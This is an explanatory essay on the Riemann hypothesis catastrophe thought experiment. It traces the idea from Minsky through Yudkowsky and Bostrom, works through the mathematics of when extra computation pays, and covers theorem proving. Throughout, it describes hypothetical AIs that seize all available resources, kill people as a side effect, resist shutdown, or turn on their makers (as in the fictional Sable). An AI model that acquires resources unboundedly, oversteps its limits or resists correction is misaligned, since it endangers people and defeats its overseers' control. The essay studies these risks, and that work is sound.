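# The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe and Research Goals That Reward Unlimited Computation

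## The thought experiment and its history

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI). Someone asks a very capable AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. More computing power would help with the task, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone on Earth, including the person who asked. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the scenario under this name in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Writers on AI risk have retold it ever since, usually to show how a request that sounds harmless could lead a powerful machine to do something terrible. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, and no catastrophe followed. The reasoning behind the story still holds, because it applies to any research goal for which more computing always helps.

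### Goals, computronium and the hypothesis

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, such as a proof of a given theorem. An instrumental goal is what an agent pursues only because it helps with the final goal, such as more computers. The AI in the story wants computers only for the proof, so it would have no reason to build more if it learned that they wouldn't help. Early writers on the subject, including Yudkowsky, used "supergoal" and "subgoal" for roughly the same distinction.

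The AI turns the planets into computronium, which is matter arranged to do as much computation as physics allows. Pablo's *Computronium*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it slightly more loosely as any physical resources whose arrangement is optimized for computing. The looser sense is enough for the story, since the AI's hardware need not reach the physical limit. Joshua Fox's Alignment Forum entry, also titled *Computronium*, gives two conditions under which an agent would want it. More computing power must make the agent better at reaching its goal, and building the computronium must not use up matter, time or effort that would serve the goal better elsewhere. Fox observed that a purely mathematical goal is the clearest case because it is all computation. An AI that wants paperclips has to divide its iron between computers and paperclips, whereas one that wants a proof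 can use all its iron for computers.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann used in 1859 to study how the prime numbers are distributed. For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …, and a standard procedure extends it to every other complex number except s = 1. The function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all of those other points have a real part of exactly ½. These zeros describe how far the true count of primes differs from a smooth estimate due to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Each zero adds a wave to the estimate, and its real part sets the strength of the wave. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, compared the zeros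 to an orchestra in which, if Riemann was right, every instrument plays at the same volume. David Hilbert put the problem on his list for the twentieth century, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution. Anyone who wanted an example of a hard question with a harmless answer would have thought of it early. Nobody knew how much work an answer would take, so an enormous effort did not sound absurd.

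Mathematicians have sometimes connected the Riemann hypothesis with frightening machines. At a Harvard workshop in October 2024, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the hypothesis, and that jobs for mathematicians would then be "the least of our problems". Sutherland was worried about how capable such a machine must be, whereas the thought experiment is about what a capable machine would do to get the proof.

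### From Hogan's novel to the 2025 version

James Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) tells an earlier, related story. Near the start, people working on the Moon ask a computer network to clear away a ridge, expecting it to send earthmoving machines. Instead, the network bombards the ridge with rock from a launcher built to move lunar material. It nearly kills the people nearby because nobody had told it to take them into account. Most of the book then follows an experiment on a space station, where researchers provoke an AI to find out whether it will learn to resist a shutdown. Yudkowsky cited the novel as the model for what he called "emergent pressures", dangerous subgoals that arise in a system although no one designed them. Hogan's network takes its task literally, as the AI in the later thought experiment does, but its task is not a mathematics problem and it does not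 try to acquire more computers.

The idea that the program would seek more computers seems to come from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, but its origin is poorly documented. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reported in one sentence of the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that Minsky "once suggested" that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the resources of Earth to build more powerful supercomputers. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had written in his glossary that, as far as he could recall, he first heard the story from Minsky, "with a slightly different phrasing". *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, describes the idea only as "possibly" originating with Minsky. No one has found a text by Minsky that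 contains the remark.

The nearest thing to a witness is K. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a technical report on safer ways of using superintelligent systems, Drexler (2015) recalled a conversation from about 1990 about how goals contain subgoals. Minsky remarked that for an infant, the huge task of learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of turning everything in the universe into computers. The infant example is the more instructive one because it shows that an instrumental goal can be vastly larger than the goal it serves, so keeping a request small does not limit the size of the project undertaken to fulfill it.

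Drexler was writing about 25 years after the event. In a later talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), he again places discussions of AI safety with Minsky around 1990 and mentions that Minsky urged him to write them up, but this is not independent confirmation because it also relies on Drexler's memory. Drexler, Yudkowsky and the textbook agree on the speaker and the basic idea, but differ on the task and on how much the machine takes. Most likely Minsky made the point more than once and changed the example to suit his audience. The chess version also differs in substance from the Riemann version because chess is a finite game. A programmer can describe in advance a procedure that would play it perfectly, by following every possible line to its end, and can see that the procedure needs an absurd amount of hardware. Nobody could have made a comparable estimate for a proof of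 the Riemann hypothesis.

Yudkowsky enlarged the scale from the Earth to the solar system, added the word "computronium", and stated explicitly that humanity dies. In 2001 he thought the catastrophe was fairly easy to avoid, which may surprise readers who know his later work. He first raised it as the kind of objection a skeptic makes to any short definition of friendly behavior. He answered that the objection works only because everyone, including the skeptic, can see at once that destroying the solar system is unfriendly. He argued that people have some inner machinery for making that judgment, and that the problem might go away if engineers could build an AI that fully understood that machinery.

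Yudkowsky's longer analysis appears under the heading "subgoal stomp", his term for a subgoal that overrides the goal it was meant to serve. He saw two ways this could happen, the first of which is an honest mistake. The AI wants to help people, someone requests a proof, and the AI starts work on it without considering what its plan would do to that person. Yudkowsky proposed a simple safeguard. A program can estimate how many grams of matter an action will affect, and a large figure should prompt it to examine the consequences at length. He also expected such mistakes to become rarer as systems grew more intelligent, since an AI intelligent enough to convert the solar system into computing hardware would also be able to recognize that people would object. And he expected small errors of the same type to appear in the laboratory long before a large one could occur.

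The other way is to make the proof the AI's supergoal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" from the builders, but he saw milder forms of the same error in many proposals for controlling AI. The person who asks for the proof has a further reason for wanting it, wants to be alive to read it, and would not kill six billion people to get it. The machine receives none of this context, only the goal "prove the Riemann hypothesis" with no higher goal. Yudkowsky's safeguards against honest mistakes don't help here, because the machine correctly predicts the deaths but has no goal that counts against them. More intelligence wouldn't help either, since it would only make the machine better at getting the proof.

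He also wrote that some subgoals, most obviously becoming more effective, are "convergent", meaning that they arise under many different supergoals without anyone specifying them. (Later authors call this instrumental convergence.) But he denied that convergence holds for every goal, since an AI with a "once-off" goal, one that no later event can undo, has no reason to go on existing after it succeeds. Finding a proof seems to be such a goal, although Bostrom later argued that remaining doubt about the answer could keep the machine working.

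The philosopher Nick Bostrom cut the story to two sentences in *Existential Risks* (2002), a catalogue of ways in which humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its potential. The paper ranks sudden disasters very roughly by probability and puts "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which we might be living. In Bostrom's version, an AI is given an unnamed mathematical problem and turns the solar system into "a giant calculating device", which kills the person who asked. He introduced the example as a case of mistakenly promoting a subgoal to a supergoal, and referred readers to an earlier draft of Yudkowsky's essay for further analysis, which shows where the story came from. His version leaves out the honest mistake in Yudkowsky's story and Yudkowsky's argument that builders could easily avoid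 the catastrophe. Later readers mostly know the story without them.

Bostrom returned to the example in *Superintelligence* (2014), whose eighth chapter covers what he called malignant failures. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes that an online reading group used for the chapter, explains that these failures involve human extinction, leave no second try, and presuppose a good deal of success, since only an extremely competent machine could cause them. The Riemann example appears there under infrastructure profusion, Bostrom's name for an AI turning most available resources into equipment that serves its goal. John Danaher, who summarized the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reported that the AI in this version has the goal of evaluating the hypothesis. "Evaluating" is a better word than "proving" or "solving" because the hypothesis might be false, in which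 case an AI trying to prove it could search forever, but finding a counterexample would complete the evaluation.

In his summary for the IEET, Danaher treated infrastructure profusion as a special form of perverse instantiation, another failure on Bostrom's list. In perverse instantiation, an AI fulfils the wording of a goal in a way that its makers would hate. Bostrom's example is an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. The Riemann case does not really fit under this heading. The frozen grin is a bad result that a better description of the goal might have ruled out. But the AI that converts the solar system produces a correct proof, exactly what the mathematician asked for, so a better definition of "proof" would not have saved anyone. The harm came from the amount of resources the AI used to get it. The Riemann example is therefore more useful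 than the smiling example for identifying research goals that are dangerous in themselves, even when stated perfectly.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to famous mathematics problems in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they changed the source of the danger. In the book's fictional scenario, a company sets its new AI, Sable, to work on such problems with a very large amount of hardware. Sable turns against its makers because training has left it with goals that nobody chose, and the long run on mathematics gives it time to think about how to pursue them. A hard problem in biology could have served the plot equally well. In the 2001 story, the machine does what its makers asked, and their mistake was in what they asked for. By 2025 Yudkowsky no longer assumed that builders could give a machine the goal they had in mind, so perfecting the request would not protect them.

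### Three claims inside the story

The 2001 story and its close relatives run together three largely independent claims, all of which must be true for the catastrophe to happen. The first is that more computation keeps raising the AI's chance of success, up to the scale of a solar system. The second is that the AI can get that much computation, whatever people do to prevent it. The third is that no other goal the AI has, and no limit built into its research goal, outweighs the gain from a little more hardware.

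The conditions for the catastrophe can occur separately. A chess program of the 1990s played better the deeper it could search and gave no weight to human life, but it was safe because it could not obtain a second processor. A rich government that wanted to settle the Riemann hypothesis could have commandeered many computers, but none did, because governments want other things far more. An AI with unlimited power and no other interests would leave the planets alone if its task were to add two numbers and then stop, provided that it did stop.

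Versions of the thought experiment emphasize different claims. In 2002, Bostrom explicitly stated the assumption about power, writing that the disaster follows "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". Yudkowsky, in 2001, focused almost entirely on what else the AI wants, and took for granted that an AI could convert the solar system and that this would help with the proof. Hardly anyone in this literature asked whether a solar system of computers would do much better on the Riemann hypothesis than a single building full of them. The argument depends on that claim as much as on the claims about the AI's power and goals, and it is the one that mathematicians and computer scientists are best placed to check.

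The people in the story die because the AI uses up what they are made of and what they live on, such as the ground, the air and the sunlight. Their deaths are a side effect, and no version of the story mentions hostility. The AI also doesn't need to want power for its own sake. It seeks control over matter because matter can be made into computers, and it would give up all that control for a shorter route to the proof. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports Bostrom making the same general point, that a superintelligence need not have evil motives to be dangerous. It is enough for it to be a powerful, nonhuman agent without common sense.

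The phrase "without common sense" can mislead, because the machine may understand what the mathematician meant. In *Superintelligence*, as Danaher quoted it for the IEET, Bostrom allowed that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But it has no reason to act on that understanding, because its final goal refers to the task and not to the wishes of the people who set it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that stories of this kind project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, he argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and asked why intelligent robots should want to depose their masters or take over the world. This objection doesn't apply to the Riemann story, which starts from the same premise. In the story, intelligence is only skill at finding means, the goal comes from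 outside, and the AI has no wish to rule anybody. Pinker's argument has more force against the assumption that the AI would have a single goal with no limits on it. If goals are separate from intelligence, a highly intelligent system need not have such a goal, and anyone who predicts the catastrophe has to explain how a real machine would come to have one.

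## When more computation is worth having

The marginal value of computation is how much one more unit raises the expected achievement of an agent's goal. A rational agent keeps acquiring computation while this value exceeds the value of what it gives up to get the unit, and then stops. An agent with a single goal measures both values by progress toward that goal. Suppose an AI's only goal is to find a proof, and another day in a data center would raise its chance of finding one by one percentage point. The day is worth using unless the AI could raise that chance by more by using the same resources another way.

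### Deciding when to stop thinking

Computer scientists developed this rule largely for game-playing programs. A chess program can always look further ahead, but its time is limited, so it has to choose which lines to examine and when to stop and move. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to two independent proposals from 1968. One came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed that a chess program choose its next computation according to the expected improvement in its move.

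Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to think about and for how long, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). In their theory, an agent always has a current best action, the one it would take if it had to act now. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the action the agent finally takes, minus what the agent loses by spending the time. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes one chapter of the book, describes the ideal procedure. The agent keeps performing whichever computation has the highest value until every remaining one has a negative value, and then it acts.

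Under this theory, a computation has no value if it cannot change what the agent does, however much the agent would learn from it. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), written before the 1991 article appeared, applies this principle to a program that plays the board game Othello. The program skipped any position that could not alter which move looked best, and it moved once further analysis was no longer worth the time. It won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves deep, while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are a small sample, but the sixtyfold reduction in positions examined is unlikely to be due to chance.

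*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives an example from biology. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, and an animal that will never move again has few decisions that the tissue could improve.

Applying the rule one step at a time can mislead. A ten-hour calculation that gives no result until the end has no marginal value in any of the first nine hours, but it may be well worth running. Hay and his co-authors proved that an agent which treats each computation as its last can stop too early but never too late. So an AI that would gain nothing from slightly more hardware might still gain from much more.

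Engineers now apply the same theory to language models, usually to save effort. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) counts the time or energy a computation takes as a reason not to run it. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, concludes that more computation is "not an objective in itself". Models do not necessarily follow the theory unprompted. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models had to share out a limited amount of text and responded only weakly to the number of points at stake.

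### The best budget for a search

Suppose an agent must decide in advance how many days of a data center to buy for a search. Success is worth 1, and the chance of success with a budget of C days is

1 − exp(−C/C0),

where exp is the exponential function and C0 measures how hard the problem is. Let C0 be one day. A budget of one day then succeeds 63% of the time, two days 86% and three days 95%. The curve describes a search in which every day that begins without success has the same chance of bringing it.

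Let each day cost 0.001, so that a thousand days would cost as much as success is worth. The net value of a budget is

1 − exp(−C) − 0.001 × C.

This is highest when exp(−C) = 0.001, where the gain from a little more computing equals the amount deducted for it. The best amount of computing is therefore the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 days, which leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. If the agent had to compute in whole days, it would do best to stop after seven, because the seventh day would add about 0.0016 to the chance of success and the eighth less than 0.0006, while each day deducts 0.001.

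The best budget grows very slowly as computing gets cheaper. If the cost falls by a factor of a thousand, to a millionth per day, the budget only doubles to 13.8 days. At a cost of 10^-100 per day, the agent would still buy only about 230 days of one data center's time. At zero cost, there is no finite best budget, because every further day still raises the chance of success, and the agent could use the whole solar system for computing. The gap between a tiny cost and no cost would be narrower for a problem on which the chance of success rose more slowly.

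### What the agent counts as a cost

An agent gives something up by computing only if it has another use for the resources. A university that uses a day of computer time on the Riemann hypothesis loses a day of climate modeling, which it also wants. An AI that values only the proof has no other goal to sacrifice, but it still has to choose between ways of finding the proof, since energy used to run the search cannot also be used to design a better search method. Once it has set aside enough for every useful alternative, it loses nothing by using the rest for more computation.

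The AI would consider harm to people only if those people could affect its work, for example by switching it off or offering it something useful. It would weigh either possibility solely by its effect on the proof.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that this problem extends to almost any goal. He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. In a conference talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he listed these resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that a system would have no built-in concern for whom it hurt in getting them. He expected a chess robot, for example, to break into other machines and behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing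 chess".

Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis makes the same point as Yudkowsky's earlier remark about convergent subgoals. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas most people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without feeling an urge to.

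Bostrom also answered the objection that a superintelligence without rivals would be content with a modest stock of resources. He argued that expansion would take few resources, because a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds could spread through much of the observable universe after a single successful launch. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the resources it gained to calculate better ways of running the planet or to build defenses around it. He concluded that the expansion might go on indefinitely "even if it were subject to steeply declining returns".

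The worked example shows how much this depends on the AI losing nothing by making more copies. If each new batch of computers involved even a tiny loss, steeply declining returns would soon end the expansion. With self-copying machines, only the first launch involves a loss, and it is worthwhile if that loss is smaller than the entire remaining chance of failure. Bostrom accepted that the conclusion may not hold for an agent without such technology, or for one whose rivals have already taken the resources.

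Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of an agent that is indifferent to people. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's total value is the sum of its values for each region. The agent gives the region where people live the same value whatever happens there. Suppose the agent can carry out a plan in that region that returns more resources than it uses, as a solar panel can generate more energy than was used to make it. If the extra resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy involves extracting resources from the human region. Richer resources in the asteroid belt would not protect the Earth, because the agent could take both.

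The model assumes an agent that always finds the best strategy, and it represents computing power only crudely. It therefore supports the claim about indifference more than the claim that extra computing helps. (Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to test how far the wider thesis holds for agents with randomly selected desires.)

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also proved that a slight concern for the human region does not protect it if the gain elsewhere is larger. How much concern is enough depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose the AI gives an intact Earth one billionth of the value it gives the proof. On the easy problem of the worked example, 21 days in the data center would reduce the chance of failure below one billionth, so destroying the Earth to reduce it further would lose more value than it gained. But if all existing computers together had only a small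 chance of finding the proof, the gain from a solar system of hardware would far outweigh the same concern.

### Stopping on success and giving up

The budget of 6.9 days assumed that the agent committed to every day in advance. If it can stop as soon as it succeeds, it uses only the days it needs, and in the example it should then set no time limit. However long the search has failed, the next day still has a 63% chance of success and uses computing worth at most 0.001. The unlimited search lasts one day on average, so it uses far less computing than the fixed budget, and its net value is 0.999 rather than 0.992. Only one such search in a thousand runs longer than 6.9 days.

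A search without a time limit can therefore stay small if computing has a cost. Hay and colleagues proved that when an agent computes in order to choose between actions, the average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent could expect to do if it knew the right choice from the start. If that value is at most 1 and each computation costs 0.001, the agent performs at most 1,000 computations on average.

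Individual cases can still run longer. In one of their examples, an agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. It simulates the uncertain option to find out which. While successes and failures stay nearly balanced, it should continue if the penalty for each simulation is small enough, and no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough. Longer runs are exponentially less likely, so the average stays finite. As the penalty approaches zero, the limit on the average also disappears.

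Stopping on success gives less protection when the agent has to build its hardware first, because ending the search doesn't undo the construction. The AI in the thought experiment converts the planets into computers before it knows how much computing the proof will take, so it might find the proof soon after dismantling the Earth.

There may also be nothing to find. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that an answer exists. If one does, the search finds it at the same rate as before, so each day of failure is evidence that there is none. After three days without success, the agent puts the chance that an answer exists at about 5%, and after 6.9 days at about 0.1%. The average gain from searching further then no longer outweighs the computation it would use, so the agent gives up. If it had started 90% confident that an answer exists, it would have searched for 9.1 days.

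An agent that loses nothing by using more computation never reaches this point. Its confidence that an answer exists keeps falling but never reaches zero, so it always has a reason to keep searching. The most dangerous request for such an agent could be a question with no answer, because it would search forever, using every resource it could get. The person asking might have no way of knowing that the question has no answer.

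### Building more computers or waiting

Ten computers running for one day do the same amount of work as one computer running for ten days, if the work can be split evenly among them. An AI that wants more computation could therefore run a single data center for a million years instead of turning planets into computers, unless it has some further reason to build.

One reason is the risk of interruption. Suppose that a single computer would need 1,000 days on average to find a proof, and that on any day there is a 0.1% chance that something ends the project for good. The proof and the interruption are then equally likely to come first, so the AI has a 50% chance of success. With ten computers its chance is 91%, and with a thousand it is 99.9%. In general, if each of n computers finds proofs at a rate r and interruptions come at a rate h, the chance of success is

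nr / (nr + h).

This calculation assumes that the new computers appear at once and provoke no opposition. If ten computers provoked ten times as much opposition as one, the chance of success would stay at 50%. Expansion helps only if it speeds up the search by a larger factor than it increases the danger.

Impatience has a similar effect. If the AI values a proof a little less for each day it has to wait, the same formula gives the expected value of the search, with h as the daily discount rate. But construction also takes time, and Bostrom noted that an agent that discounts the future very heavily has little reason to invest. Suppose the AI must stop searching for 100 days to build nine more computers. At a discount rate of 0.1% a day, building first is worth 0.82 and continuing with one computer is worth 0.50, so the AI builds. At 10% a day, building first is worth only a few millionths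 and continuing is worth 0.01, so the AI keeps searching with the computer it has.

Improving software involves the same choice. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, observes that making a system more efficient uses resources only once but brings benefits for the rest of the system's life, so an improvement is worth more the sooner it is made. This is a strong reason to start with improvements in a project that will last for centuries, but it would be wasteful to spend a week on a faster algorithm for a search that should take a day.

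Discounting the future doesn't necessarily end expansion. Bostrom pointed out that although resources gained in the distant future are worth almost nothing today, so are the resources used then to gain them. If launching a spacecraft in 100 million years would be worthwhile at the time, discounting the resources gained and used equally doesn't change the decision.

Usable energy is finite, even for an AI that can wait. Fuel that can be stored indefinitely can run one slow computer as well as many fast ones. But sunlight is lost unless it is captured, and a single data center would capture almost none of it before the Sun died. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI would have to set out early to collect their matter, even if it did the computing much later.

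An agent that is perfectly patient, faces no danger and never runs out of energy has no reason to hurry. When h is zero, the formula gives a success probability of 1 for any number of computers, including one. The agent might still want more memory, since a proof could be too long for its machine to store, but it would not need more speed. No real system meets these conditions, because hardware fails and people switch machines off. Still, an AI that expects to keep running has less reason to expand than one that expects to be shut down tomorrow.

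### Three shapes of goal

Goals also differ in how much a machine can gain from more computation. Bostrom's examples of goals that a machine might have include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely. The sand count can be completed, but there are always more decimals to calculate.

Calculating the first million decimals of pi is a capped goal, meaning that an agent can fully achieve it and more computation then adds nothing. Proving a given theorem seems to be capped too, though nobody knows beforehand how much computation it will take. A goal is open-ended if more computation can always add something. One example is stating pi as accurately as possible, with a score of 1 minus the error. Each new decimal removes roughly nine tenths of the remaining error, so the score approaches 1 without ever reaching it. Another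 example is earning one point for every correct decimal, where the score can grow without limit.

The two open-ended goals call for exactly the same calculation, and a machine with either goal never stops if computing carries no penalty. A penalty of 0.001 per decimal makes the machine rewarded for accuracy stop after three decimals, since the fourth would reduce the error by at most 0.0009. The machine rewarded with points gains 1 from every decimal, so it never has a reason to stop as long as the penalty is below 1.

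The two goals also differ in how much risk they justify. Seizing the solar system is a gamble, because people might resist and destroy the machine. An AI whose score cannot exceed 1, and which already expects 0.999 by working quietly, should refuse any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of losing everything. An AI that collects decimals should accept even a 50% chance of losing everything if success would more than double its expected total. Bostrom warned that such a machine might cooperate with people only until it expected to get more decimals by destroying them.

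## Theorem proving as a goal with an end at an unknown distance

Proving a theorem is a capped goal if a proof exists. A simple program would then eventually find one without any mathematical insight. It needs a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The language has a finite alphabet and a proof is a string of characters, so the program can generate every possible string in order of length and pass each one to the proof assistant. Nearly all the strings are gibberish, and a few are correct proofs of other theorems. The program stops when the proof assistant accepts a string as a proof of the right theorem.

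The method works because checking a proof takes a finite number of mechanical steps, even when finding it would take a person years. If the shortest proof has n characters, the program reaches it after a finite number of strings, however large n is. If no proof exists, the program runs forever. Someone watching the program could never tell from its failures alone whether a proof exists.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a version that produces no gibberish. The program starts from the axioms and applies every rule of inference in every possible way to whatever it has derived so far, so it eventually derives every statement that follows from the axioms. The paper's example is ZFC, the system of set theory usually used as the foundation of mathematics. To decide a statement rather than just prove it, a program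 can run the same search and stop when it finds a proof of either the statement or its negation.

### Why no formula gives the distance

In the data center example, the agent knew how hard its problem was and could work out a budget. No rule can provide such a budget for proofs in general. Suppose a rule took the length of a statement and returned the maximum number of characters in its shortest proof, if it has one. A program could then test every string up to that length. If none was a proof, the statement would have no proof. The program could therefore decide, for any statement, whether a proof exists.

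Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that there is no such method. Turing's argument supposes that a program H could predict whether any given program eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program that applies H to its own code, runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H would be wrong about this program, so a perfect H cannot exist.

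If a program stops, the step-by-step record of its run proves that it stops. A method that could tell whether any given statement is provable could therefore tell whether any given program stops, by checking whether "this program stops" is provable. (This assumes that the axioms don't prove false statements of that kind.) No method can tell for every program whether it stops, so no method can tell for every statement whether it is provable, and no computable rule limits the length of a provable statement's shortest proof.

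For statements of a given length, there is a limit to how long a proof needs to be. There are only finitely many statements of 100 characters, for example, so one of the provable ones needs the longest proof. But no program can calculate this limit for every length. For any formula a program can compute, even one that grows far faster than 2^n, where n is the length of the statement, some provable statement has no proof as short as the formula allows.

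None of this implies that any particular theorem is hard to prove. The result concerns all statements together, so it allowed for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that filled a notebook or one too long for any solar system to store. Before November 2026, nobody could have told the AI in the thought experiment which to expect.

### The hypothesis as a claim about whole numbers

The usual statement of the Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers. Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, replaced it with an inequality about ordinary whole numbers:

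σ(n) ≤ H(n) + exp(H(n)) × log(H(n)).

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and log is the natural logarithm. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28 and the right side is about 28.3, so the inequality holds. Lagarias proved that it holds for every positive whole number if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

His proof rests on an earlier criterion due to Guy Robin. According to Robin, the hypothesis is true if and only if

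σ(n) < e^γ × n × log(log(n))

for every n from 5,041 upward, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Robin's inequality has to start there because it fails at 5,040, whose divisors add up to 3.838 times the number itself, while the right side is only about 3.817 times the number. Lagarias wanted a statement with no exceptions and no unexplained constants. His right side is slightly larger than Robin's, so if the hypothesis is true, Robin's result covers every number from 5,041 on, and a colleague checked the smaller ones by computer. If the hypothesis is false, Robin had shown that divisor sums exceed his limit infinitely often by a certain margin. For large enough numbers this margin is wider than the gap between the two right sides, so Lagarias's inequality fails as well.

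The inequality is connected to primes because the numbers with the largest divisor sums for their size are products of all the small primes. If the hypothesis is false, there are infinitely many points where the count of primes exceeds Gauss's estimate by much more than the hypothesis allows, and products of the primes up to such points can have larger divisor sums than the inequality permits. A small excess over Gauss's estimate does not violate the inequality.

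A program can search for a counterexample by taking n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, calculating both sides, and stopping if the left side is ever larger. If the Riemann hypothesis is false, the program will stop after a finite time, and the number it stops at will disprove the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the program will never stop, and the task will remain unfinished however many numbers it checks.

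### A machine that never halts

Yedidia and Aaronson built a program of this kind as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Their machine has 5,372 states, a measure of the table's size, and halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. It tests a different inequality, which they also credited to Lagarias and rearranged so that the machine handles only positive whole numbers. They wanted as few states as possible and did not care about speed. A more direct translation of the same program needed 36,146 states.

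Others soon made the machine smaller. In *Three announcements*, an updated blog post, Aaronson reported a 1,008-state version by Stefan O'Rear, then a 744-state version by Yuri Matiyasevich, O'Rear and Aaronson. The figure of 744 was still current in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). In September 2026, Joseph M. Shunia published a preprint with a 120-state machine, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin on small Turing machines. Each state needs one rule for each of two symbols, so the question fits in a table of 240 short rules. In *The Riemann Hypothesis in Computer Science*, Matiyasevich (2018) expressed the same question with 24 registers and 128 instructions on a register machine, which stores whole numbers instead of symbols on a tape.

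In principle, running such a machine for long enough would settle the hypothesis either way. The busy beaver number BB(k) is the largest number of steps that any k-state machine can take on an initially blank tape before halting. If the 120-state machine were still running after BB(120) steps, it would never halt, and the hypothesis would be true. But BB(k) grows faster than any computable function. BB(5) is 47,176,870, and a laptop can easily run that many steps. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than a tower of powers of two, 2^2^2^…, whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. No physical computer could run for that many steps, and BB(120) is far larger.

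On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct and that it proved the right statement. The Turing machine that looks for a counterexample therefore never halts, and no one had to run it to find this out.

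Aaronson had pointed out ten years earlier, in a comment under his blog post, that a proof would make the competition for the smallest machine trivial, because once people know that the hypothesis is true, a one-state machine that loops forever is equivalent to it. People had needed 120 states to build an equivalent machine without knowing whether the hypothesis was true.

### What trillions of checked zeros were worth

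Before the proof, computers had checked trillions of the zeros that the hypothesis concerns, and all had a real part of exactly ½. These checks could have disproved the hypothesis but could not prove it, because infinitely many zeros remained.

They were also weaker evidence than one might expect from the number, because patterns among the primes can hold up to extremely large numbers before they break. Past the first few numbers, Gauss's estimate has been larger than the true count of primes everywhere anyone has compared them. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the true count overtakes the estimate infinitely often. The lowest known place where this happens is near 10^316, far beyond any direct count. Lagarias similarly observed that any counterexample to his inequality would have to be very large and would violate it only slightly.

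Turing designed a machine to calculate zeros. According to his biographer Andrew Hodges, whose account appears in *A. Turing and the computation of zeta zeros*, he had apparently decided that the hypothesis was probably false and that brute force could find a zero in the wrong place. The plan was sensible given that belief, but the machine could have finished the task only if the hypothesis was false.

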